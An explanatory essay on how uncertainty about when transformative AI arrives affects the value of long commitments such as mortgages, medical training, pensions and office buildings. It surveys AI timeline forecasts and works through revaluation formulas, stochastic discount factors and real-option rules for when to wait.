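# Making long-term commitments when the timing of transformative AI is uncertain

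## What is a long commitment, and what about AI is uncertain?

A long commitment is a purchase, debt or promise that is hard to reverse and whose burdens or benefits last ten years or more. Common examples are houses, professional degrees, pensions, office buildings and government bonds. Lenders, actuaries and investors have old and fairly good methods for handling the usual risks to such commitments, such as recessions, illness and inflation. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes living standards or the value of human work at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The usual methods handle it badly because there are no past arrivals from which to estimate its frequency. It might arrive well before a mortgage signed today is paid off, after that, or never, and it could greatly and quickly change the value of a house, a skill or a promise.

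### Three commitments and what they are worth

Here are three long commitments made in 2026, with illustrative figures. A couple borrows $400,000 to buy a house, at a fixed 6% over thirty years. They will pay about $2,400 a month until 2056, and because the early payments go mostly to interest, they will still owe about $335,000 after ten years. A 22-year-old enters medical school in the United States and faces four years of study, then three to seven years of supervised hospital work, before earning a full doctor's income from about age 30. An employer promises a 35-year-old worker a pension of $20,000 a year from age 65.

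The pension promise costs the employer its present value today, which is what the future payments are worth now, after discounting. A later payment is worth less than an immediate one because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a buyer or lender marks a payment down for delay and, usually, for risk. At a discount rate of 4%, the first $20,000, due in thirty years, has a present value of $20,000 ÷ 1.04³⁰, or about $6,170, which is the amount the employer would need to invest now at 4% to make the payment. At 5%, the present value is about $4,630, a quarter less, although the promised payment is the same. If the payment were due in five years, the same rise in the discount rate would reduce its present value by less than 5%.

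Duration measures this sensitivity as the approximate percentage fall in an asset's price when its discount rate rises by one percentage point. The standard formula gives about 29 for the payment thirty years away and a little under 5 for the payment five years away. The formula is exact only for tiny changes in the rate, so a full-point rise lowers the value of the thirty-year payment by 25% rather than 29%. AI could therefore change the value of a distant promise by moving interest rates, even if it didn't affect anyone's ability to pay.

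The medical student is also buying an asset, human capital, which is the present value of a person's future earnings from work. For most 22-year-olds, it is worth far more than anything else they own. The student's human capital has an unusually long duration because nearly all the income that repays the training is more than eight years away.

The three commitments also differ in irreversibility, meaning how much of the money or time put in is lost after a change of plan. The couple can sell the house and lose a few per cent of its price in fees and taxes. The student can leave medicine but cannot recover the years spent training. The employer may be able to stop adding to the pension, though the law in many countries protects what the worker has already earned. An exit that looks easy in normal times may also fail when it is most needed. If AI lowered house prices across a city, the couple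 would have to sell at the lower price and would still owe the same debt. The theory of the value of waiting addresses how much irreversibility should delay a decision.

### Four uncertainties that people run together

When transformative AI will arrive is only part of the uncertainty in all three commitments, and for some of them it is perhaps the smaller part.

The first uncertainty is when AI will reach a given capability. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level. The choice of level matters a lot, because the same forecaster's timelines for AI that can write software and AI that can practise medicine can be decades apart.

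How fast a capability will spread is also uncertain. Many economists regard AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, improves over time and prompts further inventions, as steam and electricity did. Such technologies need complementary changes. Even if a program reads scans as well as a radiologist, a hospital still has to buy it, a regulator has to permit it and an insurer has to pay for its use, and any of these steps can take years.

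Even if we knew all the dates and speeds, we still wouldn't know whether a revaluation, a lasting change in what an asset or skill can earn, would raise or lower the earnings of a particular one. Cheap diagnosis could reduce what patients will pay for a doctor's judgement, but it could also find more disease and bring in more patients for treatment that people still have to do by hand. A house near a cluster of law firms might lose its buyers, or it might gain value because land stays scarce while most other things become cheap.

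Finally, it is uncertain who will receive the gains. Suppose that software halves the time a doctor spends on each patient. The saving could go to patients as lower prices, to hospital owners as profit, to the AI company as licence fees, or to doctors who see twice as many people at the old fee. Total income rises in every case, but the medical student's investment pays off handsomely only in the last. The worker with the pension faces a similar risk, because a boom helps little if AI drives the employer who promised the pension out of business.

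Two people can therefore expect transformative AI in the same year but disagree about whether to enter medical school, or make the same choice even though their forecasts differ by twenty years.

### How far informed forecasts differ

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, reports the results of a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI) taken that April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance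 that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's central estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming before 2039 and a 25% chance of it coming after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

This definition tests ability and price, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. A system that costs five times as much as a human could pass the test and still go largely unused. A system could also have transformative effects without passing. When the same panel was asked about AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, experts gave on average a 24% chance to a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and 11% to something greater still. Together these give a 35% chance of effects at least that large by 2040, while the panel's answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI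 by 2039. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that many panellists expect very large effects from systems that would fail the AGI test.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures something much narrower, and does so directly instead of asking for opinions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then fit a curve for each AI system that relates task length to the chance of success. A system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 between two models released two and a half months apart. By then the test was running short of hard tasks, and the 95% interval around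 the 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); the update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

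The rate at which AI time horizons double is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

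For anyone considering paying for a degree or a building, the larger doubt is how much we can infer about the rest of the economy from AI's time horizon on mostly checkable software tasks. METR's November update also included work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark and internal horizons could both still be rising quickly, but a gap of that size shows that a date read off a benchmark curve can be several doubling times too early for workplace tasks of the same length.

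For *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed US adults and its own staff in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions about what they expected from AI. Among US adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff see unreleased systems and use AI all day, so they are better informed about capability. But they also work for a company whose value depends on it, and they know less than most people about how a hospital or a building firm adopts new tools.

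The survey is most useful for separating the beliefs that go into a forecast. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to estimate the growth implied by each person's answers. According to a Korean-language summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median US adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves on a task contributed most to that gap. Yet Sacher and colleagues found nearly the same link in both groups between expecting AI to do more of one's own job and expecting higher unemployment.

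The shortest forecasts come from people who watch AI research itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote on 10 November that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. In August, the most bullish of them had a median forecast of just before 2029. They shortened their forecasts because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that AI progress at the company was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

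One group of informed people names 2027 and another 2050. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since automating one occupation is a lower bar than outperforming professionals in all of them. Part comes from timing, because the panel answered six months before the METR assessment appeared. The rest is disagreement about what follows once AI research is automated. METR (2025) had already found informed people divided over whether the resulting speed-up would transform the economy.

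Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In April the panel's median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete with 80% success would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In January Cotra expected a 24-hour horizon at 50% success by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast much too conservative. Since a specialist's view can change that much in two months, a thirty-year contract should probably not depend on the latest forecast.

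### Arrival rates

Using any of these forecasts in a valuation requires converting it into an arrival rate, λ, which is the probability that a revaluing event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. With a constant rate, the chance of the event within n years is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At 5% a year, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, within ten years and about 79% within thirty. The chance never reaches 100%, because each year's 5% applies only to the cases in which the event has not yet happened.

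Real timelines rarely have a constant rate, although assuming one is convenient. The panel's answers show this. Multiplying the median expert's 80% by the conditional quartiles gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. These yearly rates connect those points:

| Period | Chance of AGI by the end of the period | Implied arrival rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
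| 2039–2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2050–2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2065–2100 | 80% | 2.0% |

This is a rough reconstruction from medians and may not match any one panellist's view. On these numbers, there is about a 49% chance that AGI arrives before the couple's last mortgage payment in 2056. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057, later than the usually quoted 2050, because the 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which covers a narrower event, implies a rate above 50% for 2027 alone.

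Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI progress can accelerate itself, because systems that speed up research help produce better systems, which speed it up further. But the same post notes that each improvement takes more work to find than the one before, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

A rate can also fall simply because people learn. Suppose someone thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year (illustrative figures again). Their combined rate for the coming year is 5.5%. If ten years pass without the event, the 10% hypothesis looks much less plausible, and the combined rate drops to about 3.5%, even though the rate is constant under both hypotheses.

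The revaluing event could also be a change in what people expect from the technology, before it arrives. House prices in a city of law firms could fall as soon as buyers become convinced that legal work is about to disappear, even if it disappears years later or never does. The arrival rate of revaluing events, which is the rate that matters to the couple, may therefore be higher than any laboratory's timeline would suggest.

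All three have to commit money before these questions are answered. The medical training might lead to thirty-five years of high earnings or to a few years of practice at a falling wage, but the tuition is the same either way. The couple pays one price for a house, and the employer sets aside one sum for a pension, though the house and the pension could turn out to be worth very different amounts depending on what happens with AI.

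## How does the chance of a sudden revaluation change what an asset is worth?

To turn an arrival rate into a price, we also need to know what the asset earns before the revaluing event and what it would sell for afterwards. For example, an office building might earn $100,000 a year in rent after costs, which buyers discount at 4%. If nothing could ever change, the building would be worth $100,000 ÷ 0.04, or $2.5 million.

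### The revaluation formula

Suppose that every year there is a chance λ of an event that resets the building's price to R. Someone who buys at a price V will have, a year later, the rent d and a building. The building is worth R if the event has happened. If it hasn't, the building is worth V again, because its prospects are exactly what they were. For the purchase to earn the discount rate r on average,

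V(1 + r) = d + λR + (1 − λ)V

and solving for V gives

V = (d + λR) ÷ (r + λ).

With λ at 5% and r at 4%, the answer depends heavily on R:

| Price after the event (R) | Value today |
|---|---|
| No event possible | 2,500 |
| 0 (nobody wants the building) | 1,111 |
| 1,000 (weaker demand for offices) | 1,667 |
| 5,000 (the land has become scarce) | 3,889 |

The same formula is a weighted average of the no-event value (d ÷ r) and R. The weight on R is λ ÷ (r + λ), which here is five ninths. R gets more than half the weight, even though the event has only a 5% chance of happening in any one year, because the building faces that chance every year for ever. If the revaluing event were the arrival of AGI and R were 1,000, the building would be worth 2,000 at the rate of roughly 2% a year implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

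These results assume that the rent never grows, the building never wears out, and r and λ are the same every year. They also assume that the event happens at most once, at the end of a year, and takes full effect immediately. R is assumed to be a known amount that does not depend on the date of the event or on interest rates. Finally, the results assume that the owner can do nothing to prepare for the event and values a dollar equally before and after it.

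If the rent and R both grow by g a year, the discount rate falls by g, and V is roughly (d + λR) ÷ (r − g + λ). At 1% growth, the building would be worth 3,333 with no event and about 1,870 with a 5% chance of falling to R = 1,000. The loss is 44%, compared with 33% without growth, because more of a growing asset's value comes from later years, which the event is more likely to affect.

The possible event also makes the building's value less sensitive to interest rates. With no event, its duration is 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25. With a 5% arrival rate, it is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, because the buyer is counting on fewer years of full rent. The second figure assumes that R doesn't change with interest rates. If R is 1,000 because the building would still earn 40 a year after the event, discounted at the same 4%, then R falls when rates rise and the duration is about 19.

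Bond investors face the same problem when a borrower might default. Duffie's *Defaultable Term Structure Models with Fractional Recovery of Par* (1998) discounts a bond's promised payments at the riskless interest rate plus an arrival rate for default, then adds the value of what creditors would recover. Default corresponds to the revaluing event and the recovery to R. The building is the simplest case of this method, with constant rates and payments that never end.

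### An uncertain date is not an average date

An arrival rate of 5% means an average wait of 20 years, but an owner who values the building as if the event will come in year 20 will overvalue it. Twenty years of rent followed by a price of 1,000 gives a value of 1,815, while the formula gives 1,667. The two differ because the event destroys 1,500 of value whenever it comes, and discounting makes an early loss much worse than a late one. Compared with an event in year 20, an event in year 5 costs the owner a further 548 in present value, while an event in year 35 saves only 304.

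Doubt about the arrival rate itself has the opposite effect. Suppose the owner thinks λ is equally likely to be zero or 10%. The building is worth 2,500 in the first case and 1,429 in the second, for an average of 1,964. If λ were certain to be 5%, the building would be worth only 1,667. The average is higher because value is convex in λ, meaning that each further point on the arrival rate lowers the value by less than the one before. Raising λ from zero to 5% lowers the value by 833, while raising it from 5% to 10% lowers it by only another 238. To use a single rate in the formula, the owner would need about 2.2%, less than half the average of the two possible rates.

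For an asset that would gain from the event, the curve bends the other way. With R = 5,000, an even chance that the probability is zero or 10% gives a value of 3,393, less than the 3,889 when it is known to be 5%. So disagreement among forecasters about whether a transformation is coming at all raises the prices of assets likely to lose from it and lowers the prices of those likely to gain, relative to what the average forecast implies.

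The effect grows with the horizon. If the rate is known to be 5%, the building has a 21% chance of getting through thirty years untouched. With the even mix, the chance is 52%, nearly all of it from the possibility that λ is zero. An owner can also spread belief over many possible rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes Sozou's result that certain spreads of belief make the chance of surviving t years exactly 1 ÷ (1 + kt), a hyperbolic curve. When k is 5%, that chance is still 17% after a century, compared with less than 1% at a constant 5% rate.

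If ten years pass without the event, the probability the owner assigns to λ being 10% falls from 50% to about 26%. That change alone should raise the building's value from 1,964 to about 2,220.

### Why money counts for more in a poorer future

So far we have treated a dollar after the event as worth the same as a dollar before it. But most people would rather have an extra thousand dollars in a year when they lose their job than in a year when they get a large bonus. An asset that pays well in bad times should therefore sell for more than one that pays the same on average but pays well in good times.

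Economists express this with a stochastic discount factor, a discount factor whose size depends on how things turn out. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, derives it from an investor deciding whether to buy slightly more of an asset. Buying means consuming a little less now, and the investor keeps buying until the satisfaction lost today equals the satisfaction expected from the payoff. The price p of a payoff x is then

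p = E[Mx], with M = β × u′(c₁) ÷ u′(c₀).

E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. β is a number slightly below one that represents impatience. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the satisfaction from one more unit of consumption when consumption is c, and it falls as c rises. M is therefore large in futures where people are poor and small in those where they are rich. The same M applies to every asset, so a riskless promise of one dollar next year costs E[M], which must equal 1 ÷ (1 + r).

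For the building, the important quantity is how much M jumps if the event happens. Let m be the value of an extra dollar just after the event, relative to its value if the event had not occurred. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a model of asset prices in a world that might suddenly stop cooling its climate artificially, uses the standard formula

m = (consumption after ÷ consumption before)^(−γ)

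where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 2, a 29% fall in consumption gives m = 2 and a 41% rise gives m = 0.5.

Take a single year with λ = 5%, r = 4% and m = 2. M is about 0.92 if the year passes quietly and 1.83 if the event comes. A promise to pay 100 only if the event comes is worth 0.05 × 1.83 × 100, or about 9.2, when it would be worth 4.8 if m were 1. Buyers are in effect pricing the event as though its chance were 9.5%. As the time step shrinks from a year towards an instant, this priced arrival rate approaches

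λ* = mλ

or 10% in this case. Putting λ* into the revaluation formula in place of λ, and keeping the interest rate observed in the market, gives 1,429 for the building with R = 1,000. With m = 0.5, λ* is 2.5% and the value is 1,923. The scarce-land case changes too. If R is 5,000 but the event makes owners rich enough that m = 0.5, the building is worth 3,462 and not 3,889, because the windfall comes when they need it least. Duffie likewise discounts with the priced rate, which finance textbooks call "risk-neutral", and not with the actual chance of default.

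Whether AI would raise or lower m depends on whose consumption is used to calculate it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. With Chen's γ of 4, m is about 3.2 for the household and 0.2 for the whole economy. At a 5% arrival rate, the building would be worth about 1,300 using the household's m and 2,200 using the economy's. The two values of m remain different because the household cannot buy the founders' stakes and other private claims that receive most of the gains. In the model, the household bids up listed AI shares as partial insurance. When the yearly chance of the breakthrough is 1%, these shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. Chen had AI agents write everything after the preface, so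 the paper is more useful as a worked example than as an estimate.

Default insurance gives some idea of how large m can get. *Corporate Credit Risk Premia* (Berndt, Douglas and colleagues, 2018) compared the cost of insuring the debts of 505 US companies between 2002 and 2015 with the losses an insurer should have expected. For each dollar of expected loss, the median buyer of protection paid an extra 75 cents in March 2005 and an extra $9.70 in January 2009, during the financial crisis. These premiums correspond to m values of 1.75 and 10.7, which would put the building at about 1,470 and 1,100 with no change in anyone's forecast of the event. The comparison is loose, since part of the premium compensates for thin trading and the expected losses are estimates. But the premium rose more than tenfold, which suggests that m may matter as much as λ and that it is highest when people are already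 frightened.

### Extinction and limitless abundance

If AI made everyone so rich that nobody wanted anything more, an extra dollar would be worth nothing and m would be zero. Extinction would also make m zero, because nobody would be left to spend the dollar.

The consumption formula for m fails in the case of extinction, because setting consumption afterwards to zero makes m infinite, which implies that investors would pay any price for money that arrives after their deaths. Chen lists the AI agents' use of zero among their slips and says that consumption after extinction is better left undefined. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) avoids the problem by assuming a random date T after which owning assets makes no difference to anyone's welfare. From then on m is zero, and asset prices are the same whether T brings extinction or unlimited consumption.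 But if a catastrophe left survivors, they would be poor, so m would be large and an asset that kept paying would be very valuable.

When m is zero, λ* is also zero, so at a market interest rate of 4% the formula again values the building at 2,500, however likely extinction is. The chance of extinction affects the building's value through the market rate instead. Let r₀ be the rate that lenders would want if no such event were possible. The market rate is then roughly r₀ + λ(1 − m), because lenders also stand to receive money that will be useless to them. If r₀ is 4% and everyone comes to believe in a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the market rate should rise to about 9%, and the building's value should fall to about 1,100. If the market rate is still 4% and already reflects that belief, r₀ must be about −1%, and 2,500 is the right value.

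The chance of an event that would make money stop mattering, such as extinction, changes the prices of all claims payable on the same date by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the ratio between two such prices therefore depends only on the futures in which money still matters. A buyer choosing between two buildings that pay rent at similar times can mostly ignore the chance of extinction, but it does matter to someone choosing between a building and a holiday.

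The argument about abundance depends more on the model's assumptions than the argument about extinction does. Andrews and Farboodi assume that marginal utility falls towards zero as consumption rises without limit. They also mention models in which the link between growth and interest rates is weaker, because people judge their consumption against a rising standard or because new kinds of goods keep appearing. In those models, people could become very rich and still care about the next dollar.

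### When the assumptions fail

AI may erode the rent gradually. If the rent were certain to shrink by 5% every year, the building would be worth 100 ÷ 0.09, or 1,111, the same as with a 5% yearly chance of losing everything. The price alone therefore doesn't show which risk the owner faces, though the difference would matter a great deal to an owner with a mortgage. A sudden event can also have slow effects. If the rent took ten years to slide from 100 to 40 after the event, R at the moment of the event would be about 1,235, and today's value would be 1,797 instead of the 1,667 it would be if the rent fell immediately. The price would still drop by nearly a third on the day of the event, before the rent began to fall.

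The formula can include several possible events, as long as only the first one to happen revalues the asset. Each event adds its own λR to the numerator and its own λ to the denominator. *The Geoengineering Put* includes three events, one of them a fusion breakthrough, each with its own arrival rate and effect on the value of money. Suppose the building faces a 5% chance of falling to 1,000 and a 2% chance of rising to 5,000. It is worth 2,273 if money is equally valuable in all futures. If m is 2 after the bad event and 0.5 after the good one, the building's value drops to 1,667.

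Events that can recur are harder to value because R must include the effect of later events. If each event cuts the rent by 60% and the 5% chance continues afterwards, the building is worth 1,429, compared with 1,667 if a single event cuts its value to 1,000. Recurring gains can leave an asset with no finite value. If each event doubled the rent, a 5% arrival rate would mean 5% expected growth, which is more than the 4% discount rate, so the discounted rents would add up to infinity. Chen's AI shares also have no finite price when a breakthrough multiplies total consumption by ten and cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was. Since nobody pays an infinite price, something held constant in the calculation would have to change, most likely the interest rate.

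An asset's value to its owner also depends on the owner's other assets. Cochrane stresses that the discount for risk depends on whether an asset does badly at the same time as everything else the investor relies on, not on how much its price varies. For example, a programmer might own an office let to a software company. If the event that empties the office also halves the programmer's consumption, then m is 4 when γ is 2, and the building is worth 1,250 to the programmer even if the market pays 1,667. Buying ten similar offices would not reduce this risk, because the same event would affect them all.

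The event could also change the discount rate. If the rent doubled to 200 but buyers now discounted at 8%, R would be 2,500 and the event would have no effect on the price. Rates may also move beforehand, since lenders tend to want more interest when they expect rapid growth. Suppose that news of faster progress raises λ from 5% to 10% and r from 4% to 5%, with R fixed at 1,000. The building's value falls from 1,667 to 1,333. A buyer who updated only λ would have valued it at 1,429.

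### Counting the same risk twice

A valuer can allow for the event in the forecast of rents or in the discount rate. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, notes that both the amount and the date of a future payment may be uncertain, and that a present value can reflect this uncertainty in various ways. A cautious valuer who adjusts for the same risk in two of these ways counts it twice.

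Suppose again that the rent is 100 before the event and 40 after it. The expected rent starts at 100 and falls towards 40 as the probability that the event has happened rises. Discounting this expected rent at 4% gives 1,667, the correct answer if m is 1. A valuer who also raises the discount rate to 9% "for AI risk" counts the risk twice and gets 873. Keeping the rent at 100 and discounting at 9% gives 1,111. This counts the risk once, but it amounts to assuming that the event leaves the building worthless.

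According to FM magazine's *FRC sets out expectations on discount rate use in reporting*, Britain's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), expects companies to keep their cash flows and discount rates consistent and to avoid counting risks twice. In its own review, the FRC praised companies that explained whether they had included risk and inflation in the cash flows or in the discount rate.

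The error is harder to spot when the rate comes from market prices. If buyers already expect the event, buildings with a rent of 100 will sell for 1,667, and the ratio of rent to price will be 6%. A surveyor who divides the rent by the 6% taken from recent sales gets the right answer without mentioning AI. One who treats 6% as the ordinary discount rate and then adds a 5% chance of the event gets 1,364, which counts the risk twice because the sale prices already reflect it.

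## When is it better to wait than to commit?

Waiting to buy a building can be better than buying it now, even if it is already worth more than it costs. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that when a buyer can postpone an investment but can't undo it, investing now uses up a real option, the right to invest later without any obligation to do so. The value of that option is part of the cost of investing. He argued that the net present value rule usually taught in business schools, which is to invest whenever the present value of the income exceeds the cost, therefore fails in these cases.

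### One building, two dates for the news

Suppose an owner can put up a building for 1,000 when the interest rate is 5%. (All the figures in these examples are illustrative, and a dollar counts the same in good times and bad.) The building earns 80 immediately. From next year it earns either 80 a year for ever, with a probability of 0.7, or 20 a year for ever, with a probability of 0.3, perhaps because AI has emptied the offices around it. The owner will know which in a year's time. Building now is worth

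−1,000 + 80 + 0.7 × 1,600 + 0.3 × 400 = 320

where 1,600 and 400 are the present values of 80 and 20 a year. Waiting a year, and building only if the news is good, is worth

0.7 × (80 + 1,600 − 1,000) ÷ 1.05 = 453.

The owner should wait, even though building now would make a profit on average.

Now suppose the answer takes five years to arrive and the building would earn 80 a year in the meantime. Building now is worth 384, because the owner collects five years of good rent even in the bad case. Waiting is worth 373, because the profit from good news is now five years away. The owner should therefore build at once, although the possible rents and their probabilities haven't changed.

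A year's delay costs the owner 80 in rent but saves about 48 in interest on the 1,000, for a net cost of about 32. If the news is bad, waiting avoids a loss of 552 in present value. Waiting a year is therefore better if the chance of bad news is above about 6% (32/552). With a five-year wait, the net cost rises to 147 and the avoided loss falls to 454, so the chance must be above 32%.

| Years until the news | Waiting is better if the chance of the bad state is above |
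|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 74% |

The timing of the news matters as much as its content. People with short AI timelines may therefore have the best reason to wait, even if they are no more pessimistic about offices than anyone else. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues do, might hope to learn a lot about office demand within three years. Someone who expects little to become clear before 2050 would give up decades of rent by waiting.

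### Why only bad news matters

The idea that irreversible choices need extra caution entered economics through disputes over land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about it in 1974. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) examined a proposed ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

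Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the 1974 model in two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now, or leave it wild and decide again after learning what each use is worth. The gain from deciding with that knowledge is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

with E for the average, as before. The gain is never negative, because choosing the better use in each future does at least as well as choosing one use for all of them. Economists call it quasi-option value.

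If the news about the building comes in a year, waiting for it is worth 453.3. Waiting a year and then building regardless of the news is worth 287.6, and the difference, 165.7, is the quasi-option value. The standard textbook, Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), measures the value of being able to postpone, which is 453.3 minus the 320 from building now, or 133.3. Fisher describes the two measures as formally equivalent, but here they differ by 32.4, the net cost of a year's delay. The distinction matters because a positive quasi-option value doesn't mean that waiting is better. If the news takes five years, the quasi-option value is still 136, but building now is better.

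According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, this reason for waiting applies only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that even under these conditions it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

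In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980; journal version 1983), Bernanke concluded that an investor should commit if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. For the building, that means committing if 32 is greater than the chance of bad news times 552.

Theesize of the good rent doesn't affect how much better it is to wait. Maoz calls this the "Bad News Principle". If the good rent from next year were 160 instead of 80, building now would be worth 1,440 and waiting 1,573. Waiting would still be worth 133 more, because after good news the owner has the building either way. If the bad rent were zero instead of 20, the gap would grow to 253. An owner choosing when to build can therefore ignore most arguments about how much an AI boom might add to rents.

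Those arguments do affect what the site is worth. Pindyck used the same reasoning to explain why, in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. A lease gave them the right to drill if prices recovered. Greater uncertainty made that right more valuable and made it less attractive to drill right away.

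Hedging doesn't necessarily remove the reason to wait. In Pindyck's example, a manufacturer can lock in next year's expected price by selling futures contracts, but should still delay building the factory. The contracts offset swings in the factory's value, but the manufacturer still has to pay for the factory if building it turns out to be a mistake.

### The investment threshold

News about rents usually arrives a little at a time. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, published in a journal in 1986, let V, the present value of a project's income, move up and down at random. The owner can pay a fixed cost I at any time to receive V, and the best plan is to wait until V reaches some level V\*. A higher V\* brings a larger profit but usually a longer wait. The plan is worth

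(V\* − I) × (V ÷ V\*)^β

today, where the second factor averages the discounting over all the possible waiting times. The V\* that makes the plan worth most is

V\* = β ÷ (β − 1) × I.

β is the percentage by which the value of the option to invest rises when V rises by 1%, and it is always greater than one. In Pindyck's version,

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the riskless interest rate and σ is volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income that the owner forgoes by waiting, as a share of V. For a building that costs 1,000, with r at 5%, the formula gives these thresholds:

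| Volatility (σ) | Payout rate (δ) | β | Build when V reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3.70 | 1,370 |
| 20% | 5% | 2.16 | 1,863 |
| 30% | 5% | 1.67 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 10% | 4.11 | 1,322 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 1.46 | 3,169 |

Volatility raises the threshold because the owner can avoid the bad outcomes by not building. A high payout lowers it because waiting gives up more income. McDonald and Siegel offer a rule of thumb for risk-neutral investors in a project whose value is not expected to grow. If the square of the volatility equals the interest rate, as with a volatility of 20% and a rate of 4%, the investors should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

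A higher interest rate can favour either waiting or committing, depending on what else changes. Pindyck holds the payout fixed. With the payout at 5% and volatility at 20%, raising the interest rate from 5% to 8% then raises the threshold from 1,863 to 2,306. McDonald and Siegel instead hold expected growth fixed, so the payout rises with the interest rate and the threshold falls from 1,863 to 1,640.

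Assuming that V moves gradually is also a poor way to model an abrupt AI shock. McDonald and Siegel add a constant yearly chance λ that V drops to zero, which has the same effect as adding λ to the discount rate. At λ = 5%, with 20% volatility and no other expected growth, the threshold falls from 1,863 to 1,558. But the same risk lowers V, because the owner now discounts rents at 10%, so the yearly rent that justifies building rises from about 93 to 156.

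If a sudden event with a constant arrival rate is the only uncertainty, there is no reason to wait, because a year without the event doesn't show whether it will happen the next year. Take the office building valued earlier at 1,667, with a discount rate of 4% and a 5% yearly chance that its value falls to 1,000. If a buyer can have it built for 1,500, building now gains 167. After a year's wait, there is a 95% chance that the buyer faces the same choice and a 5% chance that the value has fallen and the buyer doesn't build. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 167 ÷ 1.04, or 152, which is less than the gain from building now.

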